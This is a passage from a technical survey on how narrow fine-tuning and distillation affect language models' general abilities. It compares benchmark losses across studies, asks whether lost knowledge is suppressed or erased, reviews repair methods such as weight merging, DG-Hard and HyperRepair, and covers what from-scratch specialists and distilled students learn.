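The table compares results from the three studies. The results from Doll and colleagues are for Qwen3 4B before its weights were averaged with those of the original model. The other results are averages over several models.

| Study | Narrow training | What the test requires | Before | After |
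|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One domain | Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| Li and colleagues | One domain | Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 67.7 | 65.9 |
| Li and colleagues | One domain | Following instructions (IFEval) | 42.5 | 34.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | Maths | Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Tang and colleagues | Coding | Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 |
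| Tang and colleagues | Coding | Answering from a passage (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | Nutrition | Answering in the requested language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Doll and colleagues | German medicine | Exam questions (MMMLU) | 64.1 | 65.9 |
| Doll and colleagues | German medicine | School maths problems (GSM8K) | 71.2 | 57.9 |

The results from Li and colleagues are the most informative here because they ran all the tests on the same fine-tuned models, so differences in training can't explain why some scores fell more than others. The models lost about 3% of their scores on both MMLU and TriviaQA but 20% on IFEval, which checks whether an answer meets requirements such as a given length or format.

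Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they ran CapTrack, a set of tests, on models with up to 80 billion parameters. Forgetting went beyond stored knowledge, and the models' default behaviour and robustness changed markedly. This also fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice scores hold up better than written answers.

Narrow training does the most damage to a model's ability to answer as asked, and much less to its performance on tests of facts. The loss of that ability makes the model look narrow, but anyone who wants a specialist to be ignorant outside its field needs it to lose the factual knowledge.

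### Averages in the German medical study

The absence of forgetting in the German medical study needs some qualification. Doll and colleagues started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on 9.5 billion tokens of medical web text, then merged it with the original model by taking a kind of weighted average of the two sets of weights. In all eight cases, the merged model's average on five general benchmarks was at least as high as the original's. (The paper gives 41.8 as the original average for Qwen2.5 3B, but its five scores average 50.2. The merged model's 50.9 is still slightly higher.)

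Before merging, seven of the eight models scored lower than they originally had on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Qwen3 4B lost 13 points, but its average over the five benchmarks fell by less than one point because its other scores rose. An average can hide a loss on one benchmark, just as a benchmark score can hide losses on single questions. Merging brought GSM8K scores back to their original level or higher in six of the eight models.

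Scores on MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, hardly needed restoring. Before merging, no model had lost 3 points or more, and six had improved. But all the tests were in German, the language of the training text, so training may have improved the models' performance in German while reducing it in other languages. A test in English or Chinese would have been a better check.

### Training length and the mix of data

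Longer training doesn't necessarily mean more forgetting. Doll and colleagues trained on 190 times the 50 million tokens assumed for a typical transfer set, and their models' exam scores barely fell. Their medical text consisted of ordinary web documents, which resemble the models' pretraining data. Nvidia's worked solutions look much less like ordinary text, and the models trained on them forgot far more.

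Among models of the same kind, more training data seems to make large losses more likely. Harmon and colleagues tested several reasoning models that started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 was trained on a small set of examples and lost 7.7 points, while Nvidia's code model of the same size was trained on a much larger set and lost 17.7. OpenThinker3, also the same size, was trained on a lot of data too but lost only 8.4 points. The researchers think this may be because its data covered a wider mix of subjects, but they stress that no single factor explains all their results.

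In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the model trained on six domains forgot more than the models trained on one, which seems to conflict with this. But the domains were narrow tasks, including translation from Cherokee, predicting legal judgments and turning spoken commands into structured data. Adding narrow tasks may give a model more ways to drift from its original behaviour without protecting any of its general abilities. A broad mix of reasoning problems could have a different effect.

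### Adapters and learning rates

In the study by Li and colleagues, models lost about as much general knowledge on average with LoRA adapters as with full fine-tuning. After training on one domain, models with LoRA averaged 59.1 on the general tests and fully fine-tuned models averaged 58.8. After training on all six domains, the averages were 56.7 and 55.5.

The individual tests differ more. After training on one domain, LoRA preserved more of the ability to follow instructions than full fine-tuning did (38.7 against 34.2 on IFEval), but slightly less factual knowledge (63.4 against 65.9 on TriviaQA). It also learned less, averaging 44.9 on the specialist tasks against 51.0. LoRA's results varied a good deal between domains, so the difference on facts may not hold in others.

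The learning rate could explain part of the disagreement between studies, but these comparisons can't show how much. Doll and colleagues used the same rate, 0.00002, for all their models. Tang and colleagues studied popular maths and coding models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose developers had each chosen their own settings. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate and smaller batches preserved 9 points of earlier abilities. That is more than the average loss in either version of the six-domain study, so a badly chosen learning rate could make one recipe look much worse than another.

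### Small models

Most specialists are small, and the evidence on whether small models forget more is mixed. In the German medical study, only the two smallest models lost MMMLU points before merging, with Qwen2.5 0.5B losing 1.0 and Qwen3 0.6B losing 2.9. This fits Marek and colleagues' finding that a very small model with a lot of pretraining may have no spare capacity. The effect is weak, though, and the loss in Qwen2.5 0.5B is small enough to be noise.

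The trend is clearer in the s1.1 models, which lost 7.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 5.3 at 14 billion and 3.9 at 32 billion. All three learned from the same kind of reasoning data, so they are fairly comparable.

Earlier work suggests the opposite. In a study by Luo and colleagues that Harmon and colleagues cite, models with 1 to 7 billion parameters forgot more as they got larger, and MMLU scores fell by about 10%. Those models were fine-tuned on several tasks in sequence, which most specialists aren't. A larger model can also lose more points because it starts with a higher score.

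Larger models can also suffer severe damage. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a coding model with 14 billion parameters lost 73.4 points on CoQA, which tests a model with a series of questions about a passage. Since the passage contains the answers, the model had probably stopped answering in the expected way, like the coding models that replied in Python.

### Merging with the original model

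Merging worked well for Doll and colleagues, and it costs almost nothing if a developer still has the original weights. The simplest version is

θ_merged = α · θ_before + (1 − α) · θ_after

where θ stands for all the model's weights and α is the share taken from the original. Doll and colleagues used a related method that treats the weights as points on a sphere, with different shares for different types of layer.

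Harmon and colleagues also tried merging three 7-billion-parameter models with their starting models, and it didn't reliably help. Even a small share of the original made Qwen2.5 Coder worse. OpenThinker3 got much worse, often repeating words without reaching an answer. Only the older OpenThinker model improved, and only slightly. The researchers suspect that merging more than two models might have helped, and that training had moved the models' weights too far apart for averaging to work. If the weights were too far apart, merging is most likely to work for a lightly trained specialist, which has probably lost less general knowledge in the first place.

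### Questions and answers from a larger model

Few of these experiments follow the usual recipe for distilling a small specialist, but *Industrial-Instruction* (Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers collected 906 technical documents from Panasonic, had one model write multiple-choice questions and answers about them, and kept about 13,600 pairs after filtering. They then fine-tuned all the weights of open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This raised the share of questions on the Panasonic documents that the models answered entirely correctly from 28.5% to 42.0%.

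Bakhtiari and colleagues made two versions of the data, one with Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model from Anthropic, and one with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Students trained on the Claude data kept essentially all of their MMLU performance, while students trained on the Qwen data lost a small but measurable amount. The Claude data were cleaner and also produced larger gains on the Panasonic questions, so in this case the students didn't have to give up general knowledge to become better specialists.

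The experiment doesn't show why the Claude data was better for retention. Xu and colleagues had found that the choice of teacher can matter more than how much the student changes on its task, and the same may be true here. The comparison probably understates forgetting, because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and the students had just practised thousands of multiple-choice questions. The comparison also uses the change in average score, so newly correct answers may have offset some lost ones.

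A developer who distils a radiology specialist from 50,000 good examples can reasonably expect its MMLU score to fall by a few points at most. The specialist may still become much worse at following requests to answer in French or in exactly three sentences, which MMLU doesn't test.

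## When off-task performance falls, is the knowledge gone?

A low off-task score doesn't show whether narrow training has suppressed the knowledge or erased it. Suppressed knowledge may need only a new prompt or a little training to recover, but a developer has to teach erased knowledge again from the start. Researchers have four main tests for telling the two apart. In most of them, recovering the knowledge is stronger evidence of suppression than failing to recover it is of erasure.

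### Four tests for hidden knowledge

The easiest test is to change the prompt. If the model answers correctly with the new wording, and the new prompt doesn't give the answer away, its weights must contain the knowledge. Jang and colleagues' experiment with capitals showed that a failure proves little, because nobody can try every prompt.

The usual reference for this test is *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024). *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Implicit task inference is the idea that a model's answer depends partly on which task it infers from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. The nutrition models that treated unrelated requests as meals fit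 this description well.

The second test reads the model's internal activations with a probe. If the probe succeeds, it shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model can use it. A powerful probe may also learn the answers from its own training examples, so researchers prefer simple linear probes and test them on new cases. If the probe fails, the information may still be in a layer or form that it can't read.

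A third option is to edit the weights without retraining. Jain and colleagues restored a model's ability to count a's by pruning a few neurons, so the remaining neurons must have held that ability. Edits to large models usually also require the original weights, to calculate what fine-tuning changed. The more of that change an edit undoes, the weaker the evidence that the fine-tuned model kept the knowledge. Undoing the whole change restores the base model and all its knowledge, even if the fine-tuned model had lost that knowledge completely.

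The last test is relearning speed. If a model relearns an ability much faster than a randomly initialised model learns it, something useful has survived, but it may not be the lost knowledge. A model that knows English will probably learn French faster than a random network does, even if it has never seen any French. It's better to compare against a model with the same general training but without the knowledge in question. It's better still to retrain on a few of the lost facts and test the others, because the retraining can't have taught those.

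According to Palit and colleagues' summary of *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), briefly retraining the model on a few old examples undid some forgetting, which suggested that the model had lost its "task alignment" rather than its knowledge. Zheng and colleagues called this spurious forgetting but left open what hides the knowledge.

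### Old facts that come back by themselves

Palit and colleagues found a case where the same fine-tuning first hides old facts and later restores them. They trained small transformers on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. Each person had six attributes, such as an employer and a birthplace. For each attribute, they randomly assigned half of the possible answers to group A and the other half to group B. Once a model had learned all the facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

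In a standard transformer, accuracy on group A fell from nearly perfect to 53% after 30 steps. It then climbed back to 93%, although the model was still training only on the new people, and later sank to 75%. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 97% of the group A facts. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy declined slowly, with no sudden collapse.

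A simplified model explains the collapse. It represents each fact by a key, which stands for the person and the question:

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

Here μ is a component that all keys share, e_i belongs to fact i alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network turns each key into a hidden state, h_i, and reads the answer from that. The effect of learning one fact on another depends on the overlap between their keys, as it did between inputs in the two-weight model. For most pairs of keys the overlap is close to α, so the hidden state of an old fact a changes at a rate of roughly

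dh_a/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old facts move together.

At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers. All the correct answers are in one half, so correcting the errors consistently moves probability to that half, and the same shift affects the old facts. Suppose the scores for an old fact are 5 for Boston, which is correct, 3 for Denver and 1 for Oslo, and that only Oslo is in the new people's half. If the shift adds 5 to every answer in that half, Oslo has the highest score, 6. But Boston still scores higher than Denver, so removing the shift restores the right answer.

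Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores from each fact's scores. At the lowest point of the collapse, the subtraction raised accuracy on group A from 53% to 99%.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. A larger shared part therefore leaves less room for the part that identifies the fact. If the individual part has length 3 and the shift has length 4 at right angles to it, the total length is 5, and normalisation leaves the individual part at 60% of the fixed length. The shift grows as long as

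σ · γ_shared − s · γ_individual > 0

where s is the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual part. The two γ values measure how much the shared and individual directions favour the correct answers to the new facts. Once the predictions have moved to the right half, γ_shared is close to zero. At that point the individual parts still favour wrong answers, so γ_individual is negative, and the loss falls when the shift drowns them out. When the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_individual turns positive and the shift gets in the way. Training then reduces it, for old facts as well as new ones. In the simplified model without normalisation, the old facts never came back.

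The slow decline afterwards comes from the individual parts of the keys, which also overlap slightly, by a different amount for each pair. The resulting changes build up, and nothing reverses them. Mixing some old facts into the training data reduced the collapse much more than the slow decline. In the simplified model, repeating 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%.

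### The same collapse in a real language model

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model that got 87% of 422 real-world test facts right. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages, or on real products and their manufacturers.

The researchers also tried editing the weights. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In each of 112 matrices, they removed the strongest pattern from this change, which accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. The table gives the percentage of facts the model recalled.

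| New facts | Step | Old facts, before edit | Old facts, after edit | New facts, before edit | New facts, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Without the edit, the old facts recovered only partly after training on invented people. They never recovered after training on products, even once the model had learned every new fact. The researchers' explanation is that a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, so the shared direction stays useful and training doesn't reverse the shift. Most specialist tasks are probably more like the products than the invented people. A radiology report, for example, is closely related to its diagnosis, so a developer shouldn't expect lost knowledge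 to return by itself.

The edit is better evidence that the knowledge survived, but it requires the original weights and removes much of the new skill. Stopping training earlier gives part of the same benefit. After 400 steps on products, the edited model recalled 66% of the new facts and 79% of the old ones. When the unedited model recalled 66% of the new facts, earlier in training, it still recalled 72% of the old ones, 7 percentage points less than the edited model.

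Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. This rules out the idea that any disturbance would help, but removing some other part of the fine-tuning change might also work. Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model and expect the natural recovery to be weaker on real data than in their simplified model.

### Keeping the strongest changes and removing the rest

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, restored lost abilities with almost the opposite edit. They also split the fine-tuning change into patterns, but kept only the strongest. They argue that the strong patterns carry the new skill and the rest are mostly noise from training on small random batches. For a square matrix, their method, DG-Hard, removes every pattern weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength. In one example matrix from Llama 3.2 3B, it kept 30 of 3,072 patterns.

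Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven tasks each and gave every resulting model nine off-task tests. In 30 of the 126 comparisons, the score dropped by at least 3 points. A repair method called DG-Hard reversed 80.9% of the damage on average. In the worst case, training on medical exam questions cut Qwen's score on school maths problems from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair brought it back to about 82%. DG-Hard also restored some of the models' lost tendency to refuse harmful requests.

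The repaired models kept 97.3% of their total scores on the specialist tasks, but they may have lost a much larger share of what they gained in fine-tuning. A model that fine-tuning had raised from 80 to 85 would keep 94% of its score even if it lost the entire gain.

DG-Hard needs no data, but it does need the original weights. It undoes the change fine-tuning made to them in nearly every direction, so a repaired model is the base model plus a fairly simple patch. The recovered ability could have come from the base weights, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model still had it. WiSE-FT, an older method that simply merges the fine-tuned model with the original, reversed 76.3% of the damage, which is within the margin of error of DG-Hard's result. DG-Hard had a clearer advantage in preserving off-task scores that fine-tuning had improved.

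The two edits also imply different locations for the damage. DG-Hard keeps the pattern that Palit and colleagues found most harmful. Palit and colleagues measured recall of facts in the early stages of training on other facts. Abro and Tahir tested finished models, and 25 of their 30 damaged cases concerned reasoning, reading or following instructions. Different kinds of forgetting may well affect different parts of the update, and neither edit gives a general way to locate lost knowledge.

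### A repair that adds something new

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small network that reads the model's internal activations and adds a correction just before the output. A gate turns the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the specialist domain, so the specialist skill should decline very little.

The researchers first trained such a repair for each of nine fine-tuned versions of a model, using general questions with correct answers. They then trained another network to produce repairs for new fine-tuned versions. This network takes as input the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the base model's on 150 general prompts. A new specialist therefore needs no further training or data from its domain, but the method requires the base model's activations and, for the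 earlier training, labelled data from outside the domain.

On three domains left out of this training, the Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models averaged about 82% of the base models' score on 15 general tests before the repair. The repair raised this to 93.4%, recovering a little over 60% of the loss, and the models kept 99.5% of their specialist scores.

Some of that gain goes beyond restoring the base model's performance. On one test, the base Qwen model scored 51.4, a version fine-tuned on reading questions scored 59.9, and the repaired version scored 70.4. The repair must have either added knowledge or taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. A single repair shared by all the Qwen models also produced about 5 of the 7 points gained on average, so most of the benefit didn't depend on what a particular model had lost.

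The results on mathematics are harder to attribute to outside information. Training Qwen to classify voice commands cut its score on competition maths problems from 39.3 to zero, and the repair raised it to 35.8. The extra network has fewer than 10 million parameters, about 0.13% as many as the main model. It's hard to believe that such a small network learned to solve those problems by itself. More likely, the main model could still do most of the problem-solving, and the extra network corrected how it answered.

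Even this is weak evidence about erasure, because Tang, Wang and colleagues made all their specialists with LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged. A fully fine-tuned specialist would be a harder test.

### An artificial language with deleted rules

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that narrow training can eventually erase knowledge. They used an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly what a model had learned.

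The grammar builds each sequence as a tree. One symbol expands into a pair of symbols, and each of those expands into another pair. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, and the model sees only these. In the main experiment, each level has 24 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of six different pairs. These pairs are synonyms because they stand for the same parent symbol. No pair belongs to two parents, so every valid sequence has only one possible tree.

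This grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences. The researchers pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on 128 million of them, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the language. They then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the other three. This training didn't explicitly penalise the deleted rules or require anything new.

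The share of expansions in the model's own output that used deleted rules soon fell from about half to almost zero. But when Luo and colleagues replaced part of an input with a deleted synonym, the model's internal activations hardly changed, and it still predicted the next symbol correctly. The activations for deleted and kept synonyms diverged, and the predictions got worse, only after orders of magnitude more training.

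A linear probe gave the same result. The researchers trained it to identify parent symbols using only the kept rules, then tested it on the deleted ones. Because the probe never trained on the deleted rules, it couldn't have learned them itself. It could succeed only if the model represented both sets of rules in the same way.

When a prompt contained deleted rules, the model almost always continued with kept rules. A tester who changed the prompt and looked only for deleted rules in the output would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost them, when it was evidently using them to interpret the prompt.

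### When the head start disappears

Luo and colleagues then retrained the model on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning. They measured how long the deleted rules took to make up 45% of the expansions at each level again. When retraining began after the fast suppression but before the slow drift, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialised model learned them. The advantage was greatest at the top level.

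After the slow drift, the model relearned only the top level faster than the random model learned it, and it relearned the other three levels more slowly. It was slower on the bottom level throughout, even when the probe could still read those rules, because a random model learns them within very few steps while the fine-tuned model first has to undo their suppression. Slow relearning by itself therefore doesn't prove erasure. These relearning results come from a single run.

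The two phases respond differently to the learning rate, η. The optimiser in these experiments, Adam, makes steps of roughly size η whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps keep pointing the same way, t of them move a weight by about η · t. If their directions are random, they partly cancel and the typical distance is only η · √t. The times needed to cover a given distance d are therefore

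t_steady ≈ d / η and t_random ≈ (d / η)²

Halving the learning rate should double the time to suppression but quadruple the time to erasure. The experiments matched both predictions, which suggests that accumulated noise causes the slow drift. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the drift but did not stop the suppression. Strong weight decay made the knowledge disappear sooner.

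This is another reason for caution about DG-Hard. If noise has erased some knowledge, subtracting the noise will restore it, but only because the original weights show what to subtract. A successful repair therefore doesn't rule out erasure.

Luo and colleagues found the same two phases in natural language. They pretrained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had largely stopped writing French well before step 100, but retraining after 100 steps of fine-tuning restored its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had only learned English.

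That English-only model provides a control missing from a comparison with random weights alone. It learned French with less data than a randomly initialised model, so some of the apparent memory of French was the benefit of knowing English. The researchers found similar results for English and Turkish, which share less structure. They also trained larger models, Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, on a single style of formatting code and found two separate phases only in some cases.

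### Steps in an ordinary distillation run

Whether a real specialist reaches the slow phase depends on its learning rate and how long it trains. With the 50,000-example transfer set assumed earlier and 64 examples per step, one pass takes about 780 steps and three take about 2,340.

In the bilingual model, the slow phase began after about 100 steps at a learning rate (η) of 0.00006. If the time to reach that phase grows with 1/η², it would begin after about 900 steps at 0.00002, the rate Doll and colleagues used for their medical models, and after about 3,600 steps at 0.00001, the peak rate in Abro and Tahir's experiments.

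| Learning rate | Estimated start of slow phase | One pass (780 steps) | Three passes (2,340 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | Step 100 | Well into it | Well into it |
| 0.00002 | Step 900 | Just before it | Into it |
| 0.00001 | Step 3,600 | Before it | Before it |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Luo and colleagues established the 1/η² rule in the artificial grammar, not in the bilingual model, and a student with billions of parameters may drift at a different speed. Larger batches and soft labels might also make the updates less noisy. A student that has reached the start of the slow phase may still have some of its general knowledge, since the French took between 100 and 1,000 steps to lose most of its head start.

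Suppression also depends on the kind of knowledge. English-only training directly teaches a model not to produce French, just as training on the restricted grammar teaches it not to use the deleted rules. Training on radiology reports doesn't teach a student to avoid Roman history in this way, so it might suppress knowledge of that history much less, but random drift could still damage that knowledge if the training went on long enough.

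Training a specialist with a low learning rate and a few passes over its data probably suppresses much more of its general knowledge than it erases. But none of these studies followed an ordinary distillation run from start to finish. A developer who needs to know whether the knowledge is still there would have to test the finished student, preferably by retraining it on some of the facts it seems to have lost and checking whether others return.

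## What does a student trained from scratch on narrow data know?

A student trained from scratch has no pretraining, so everything it learns comes from its training examples or its teacher. Even a student trained only on radiology can learn a good deal beyond radiology if it is trained on text or to match a teacher's probabilities. A few specialists that never handle ordinary language learn little outside their specialty.

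### Stories, board games and puzzles

Early models trained from scratch on narrow data were mostly tools for studying how networks learn. TinyStories, a 2023 dataset, consists of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories from it. Othello-GPT learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello by training only on lists of moves. Probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations, although its training data included neither the board nor the rules.

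A model trained only on children's stories presumably learns a little about whatever appears in them, such as families, animals and the weather. Othello-GPT is trained only on squares on a board, so it's hard to see what else it could know about.

Recent from-scratch specialists solve much harder problems. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), whose best versions have 5 to 7 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Qwen3 0.6B. TRM learns from correct solutions and has no teacher, so it isn't distilled. It keeps a draft answer, y, and a set of working notes, z. Given a puzzle x, a single network f with two layers improves both:

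z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

The model runs this cycle three times in each round of improvement, or 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers of computation a round, and it does up to 16 rounds.

The table compares TRM with its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 27 million parameters), and with DeepSeek R1, a general language model (671 billion parameters). In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

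| Test | Training data | TRM | HRM | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 1,000 puzzles, each shuffled 1,000 ways | 87.4% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Maze-Hard | 1,000 mazes, each in 8 orientations | 85.3% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 960 tasks, each altered 1,000 ways | 44.6% | 40.3% | 15.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,280 tasks, each altered 1,000 ways | 7.8% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

The general models in this comparison date from 2025, and not all of them did badly. Grok 4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1. Still, TRM did remarkably well for its size, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists it as the winner of the 2025 paper award. Most 2024 entries were pretrained transformers with 1 to 7 billion parameters, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), while HRM and its successors train from scratch on the competition's own tasks.

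Each row of the table needs its own training run. The Sudoku network takes 81 cells and returns 81 cells, so it can't accept a history question or even a maze. Jolicoeur-Martineau also specialised its design for Sudoku by replacing the usual attention layers with simpler ones that suit a small fixed grid, which raised the score from 74.7% to 87.4%. A network with the simpler layers scored zero when trained on mazes.

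Giving TRM four layers instead of two, with about the same amount of computation, lowered its Sudoku score to 79.5%, probably because the larger network overfitted. Hinton and colleagues advised against shrinking their image specialists, which benefited from modelling other classes. TRM has no other classes to learn from, so extra capacity mostly helps it memorise its training data.

### Knowing less than the task

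On ARC-AGI, TRM's knowledge is narrower than its score suggests. The model gives every puzzle its own embedding, a learned vector that identifies it. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version of the model on 400 puzzles. Given the same grids, it solved 40% with the correct embeddings and none with blank or random ones.

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the tag retrieves a small program for that puzzle and that the rest of the network runs it, but they didn't look inside the network. If they're right, the model can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained a tag for it. The 40% also depends on a vote among 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and with a single attempt the model solved 29.25%.

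Newer versions have improved the scores without obviously widening the range of tasks. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the draft and the notes into one state with fast-changing and slow-changing parts, and read the answer only from the slow parts. At the same size, their model beat TRM by 3.8 percentage points on Sudoku-Extreme and by 8.4 on a set of six other types of pencil puzzle. It also beat TRM's published score on ARC-AGI-1 by 5.4 points. They cite other 2026 models that reach 98.75% and 99.90% on Sudoku-Extreme, the first by choosing among many parallel attempts.

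A student trained from scratch can also fail to generalize within its own task. When Glass and colleagues trained a plain model with a single state and no slow parts, its accuracy was over 99% on the training puzzles but only 52.5 to 57.4% on new ones.

### English in Python files

Few useful specialists have training data as free of general knowledge as Sudoku grids. Python programmers, for example, write comments and documentation in English and name their variables after real things. Their files also contain lists of countries and currencies, tables of public holidays, conversion factors, and test data full of cities and surnames. A model that learns to predict Python files has to predict all of this, so its task includes some general knowledge.

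Codex did no better when it started from GPT-3's weights than when it was trained from scratch, which may mean that Python files contain a lot of usable English. If a tenth of Codex's 159 gigabytes of training data was comments and documentation, that would be about 4 billion tokens of English, far more than some small language models get in all their pretraining.

On the same assumption, a transfer set of 50 million tokens would contain only 5 million tokens of English. Most of the stray facts in it would appear once or twice, and a small model probably wouldn't retain many of them. A student of ordinary size trained from scratch might therefore learn some English grammar and common vocabulary but few facts about the world.

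Those facts will also tend to be close to the specialty. Radiology reports contain a lot about anatomy and tuberculosis and nothing about Roman emperors. This matters for the safety case because a developer who wants a medical model to lack knowledge of pathogens can't achieve that just by starting from random weights. If the teacher writes the answers, it may also add explanations that no radiologist would put in a report.

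### Digits missing from the transfer set

A teacher's probabilities can also convey knowledge that is missing from the transfer set. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student with no pretraining learned to recognise the digit 3 without seeing an example of it.

The mechanism depends on temperature. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that the teacher considers to have one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For another 2, the figures might be the other way round. These probabilities are too small to affect training directly, but at temperature T an answer's weight relative to the top answer becomes

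(p_i / p_top)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 20, the value used for digits, the 3 gets a weight of about 0.50 and the 7 about 0.35, compared with 1 for the 2. From thousands of such images, the student learns which strokes make a digit look more like a 3.

The table shows errors on the 10,000 test images, before and after the researchers corrected the student's biases.

| Digits in the transfer set | Errors before correction | Errors after correction |
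|---|---|---|
| All ten | 74 | – |
| All except 3 | 206 | 109 |
| Only 7 and 8 | 4,730 | 1,320 |

Raising the student's bias for the digit 3 multiplied the odds it gave that answer by about 33, and it then made only 14 errors on 3s. The corrected student had never seen a 3 in training, yet it made fewer errors in total than a small network trained on every digit with ordinary labels and no teacher, which made 146.

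The student that saw only 7s and 8s made 1,320 errors on the test set after correction. Even if all of them fell on the about 8,000 images of other digits, the student recognised more than 83% of the digits that were missing from its training. The researchers chose both corrections to give the best results on the test set, so the results somewhat overstate the student's accuracy. But adjusting one or two numbers couldn't have taught it to recognise eight digits.

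This probably works much less well for subjects far from the training data. A 2 shares most of its strokes with a 3, but a radiology report shares very little with Roman history. The probability a teacher gives to "Augustus" after "no evidence of" carries almost no information about who he was. The student also needs the teacher's probabilities, because written answers alone don't show which other words were likely.

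Language models can pass on at least some traits this way. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained teachers to prefer an animal, such as a bear or a lion, and distilled them into Pythia students with 160 million parameters. With soft labels, all the students picked up some of the preference, and those that shared a base model with their teacher picked up no more than those that didn't. A student trained from scratch might therefore pick up such traits too, but all of these students were pretrained.

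Facts may be harder to pass on than leanings. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing teachers that had learned extra facts, an extra skill, both or neither. The students were also pretrained. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text, so a fact it doesn't know may seldom come up.

### Korean and a fresh start

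Hinton and colleagues' teacher had learned to recognize the missing digits, and its probabilities reflected this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied teachers that no longer showed a skill or had never learned it.

In one experiment, a reference model with 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. A second model with the same architecture, called the oracle, was then trained on the English alone. Two students learned to imitate the oracle on a mixture of English and Korean text, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. By the end, both students' predictions closely matched the oracle's, so both behaved like models that had never learned Korean.

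The researchers then trained each model on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates and compared each model's best result. The student that started from the reference model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in 300-million-parameter models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

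The pretrained student kept its hidden knowledge of Korean even though it was directly trained to predict Korean text badly. This is good evidence that training a pretrained student to match a teacher's behaviour doesn't leave it with the same knowledge as a student trained from scratch.

Developers seldom have an oracle, so in the next experiment the researchers suppressed the unwanted skill in the reference model and then used that model as the teacher. One of their three methods trained the model to make its predictions on that skill as close to random as possible. The table gives the results of this method.

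| Measure | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on English | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Loss on Korean | 3.47 | 12.38 |
| Accuracy in addition and subtraction | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy in multiplication and division | 86.8% | 1.3% |

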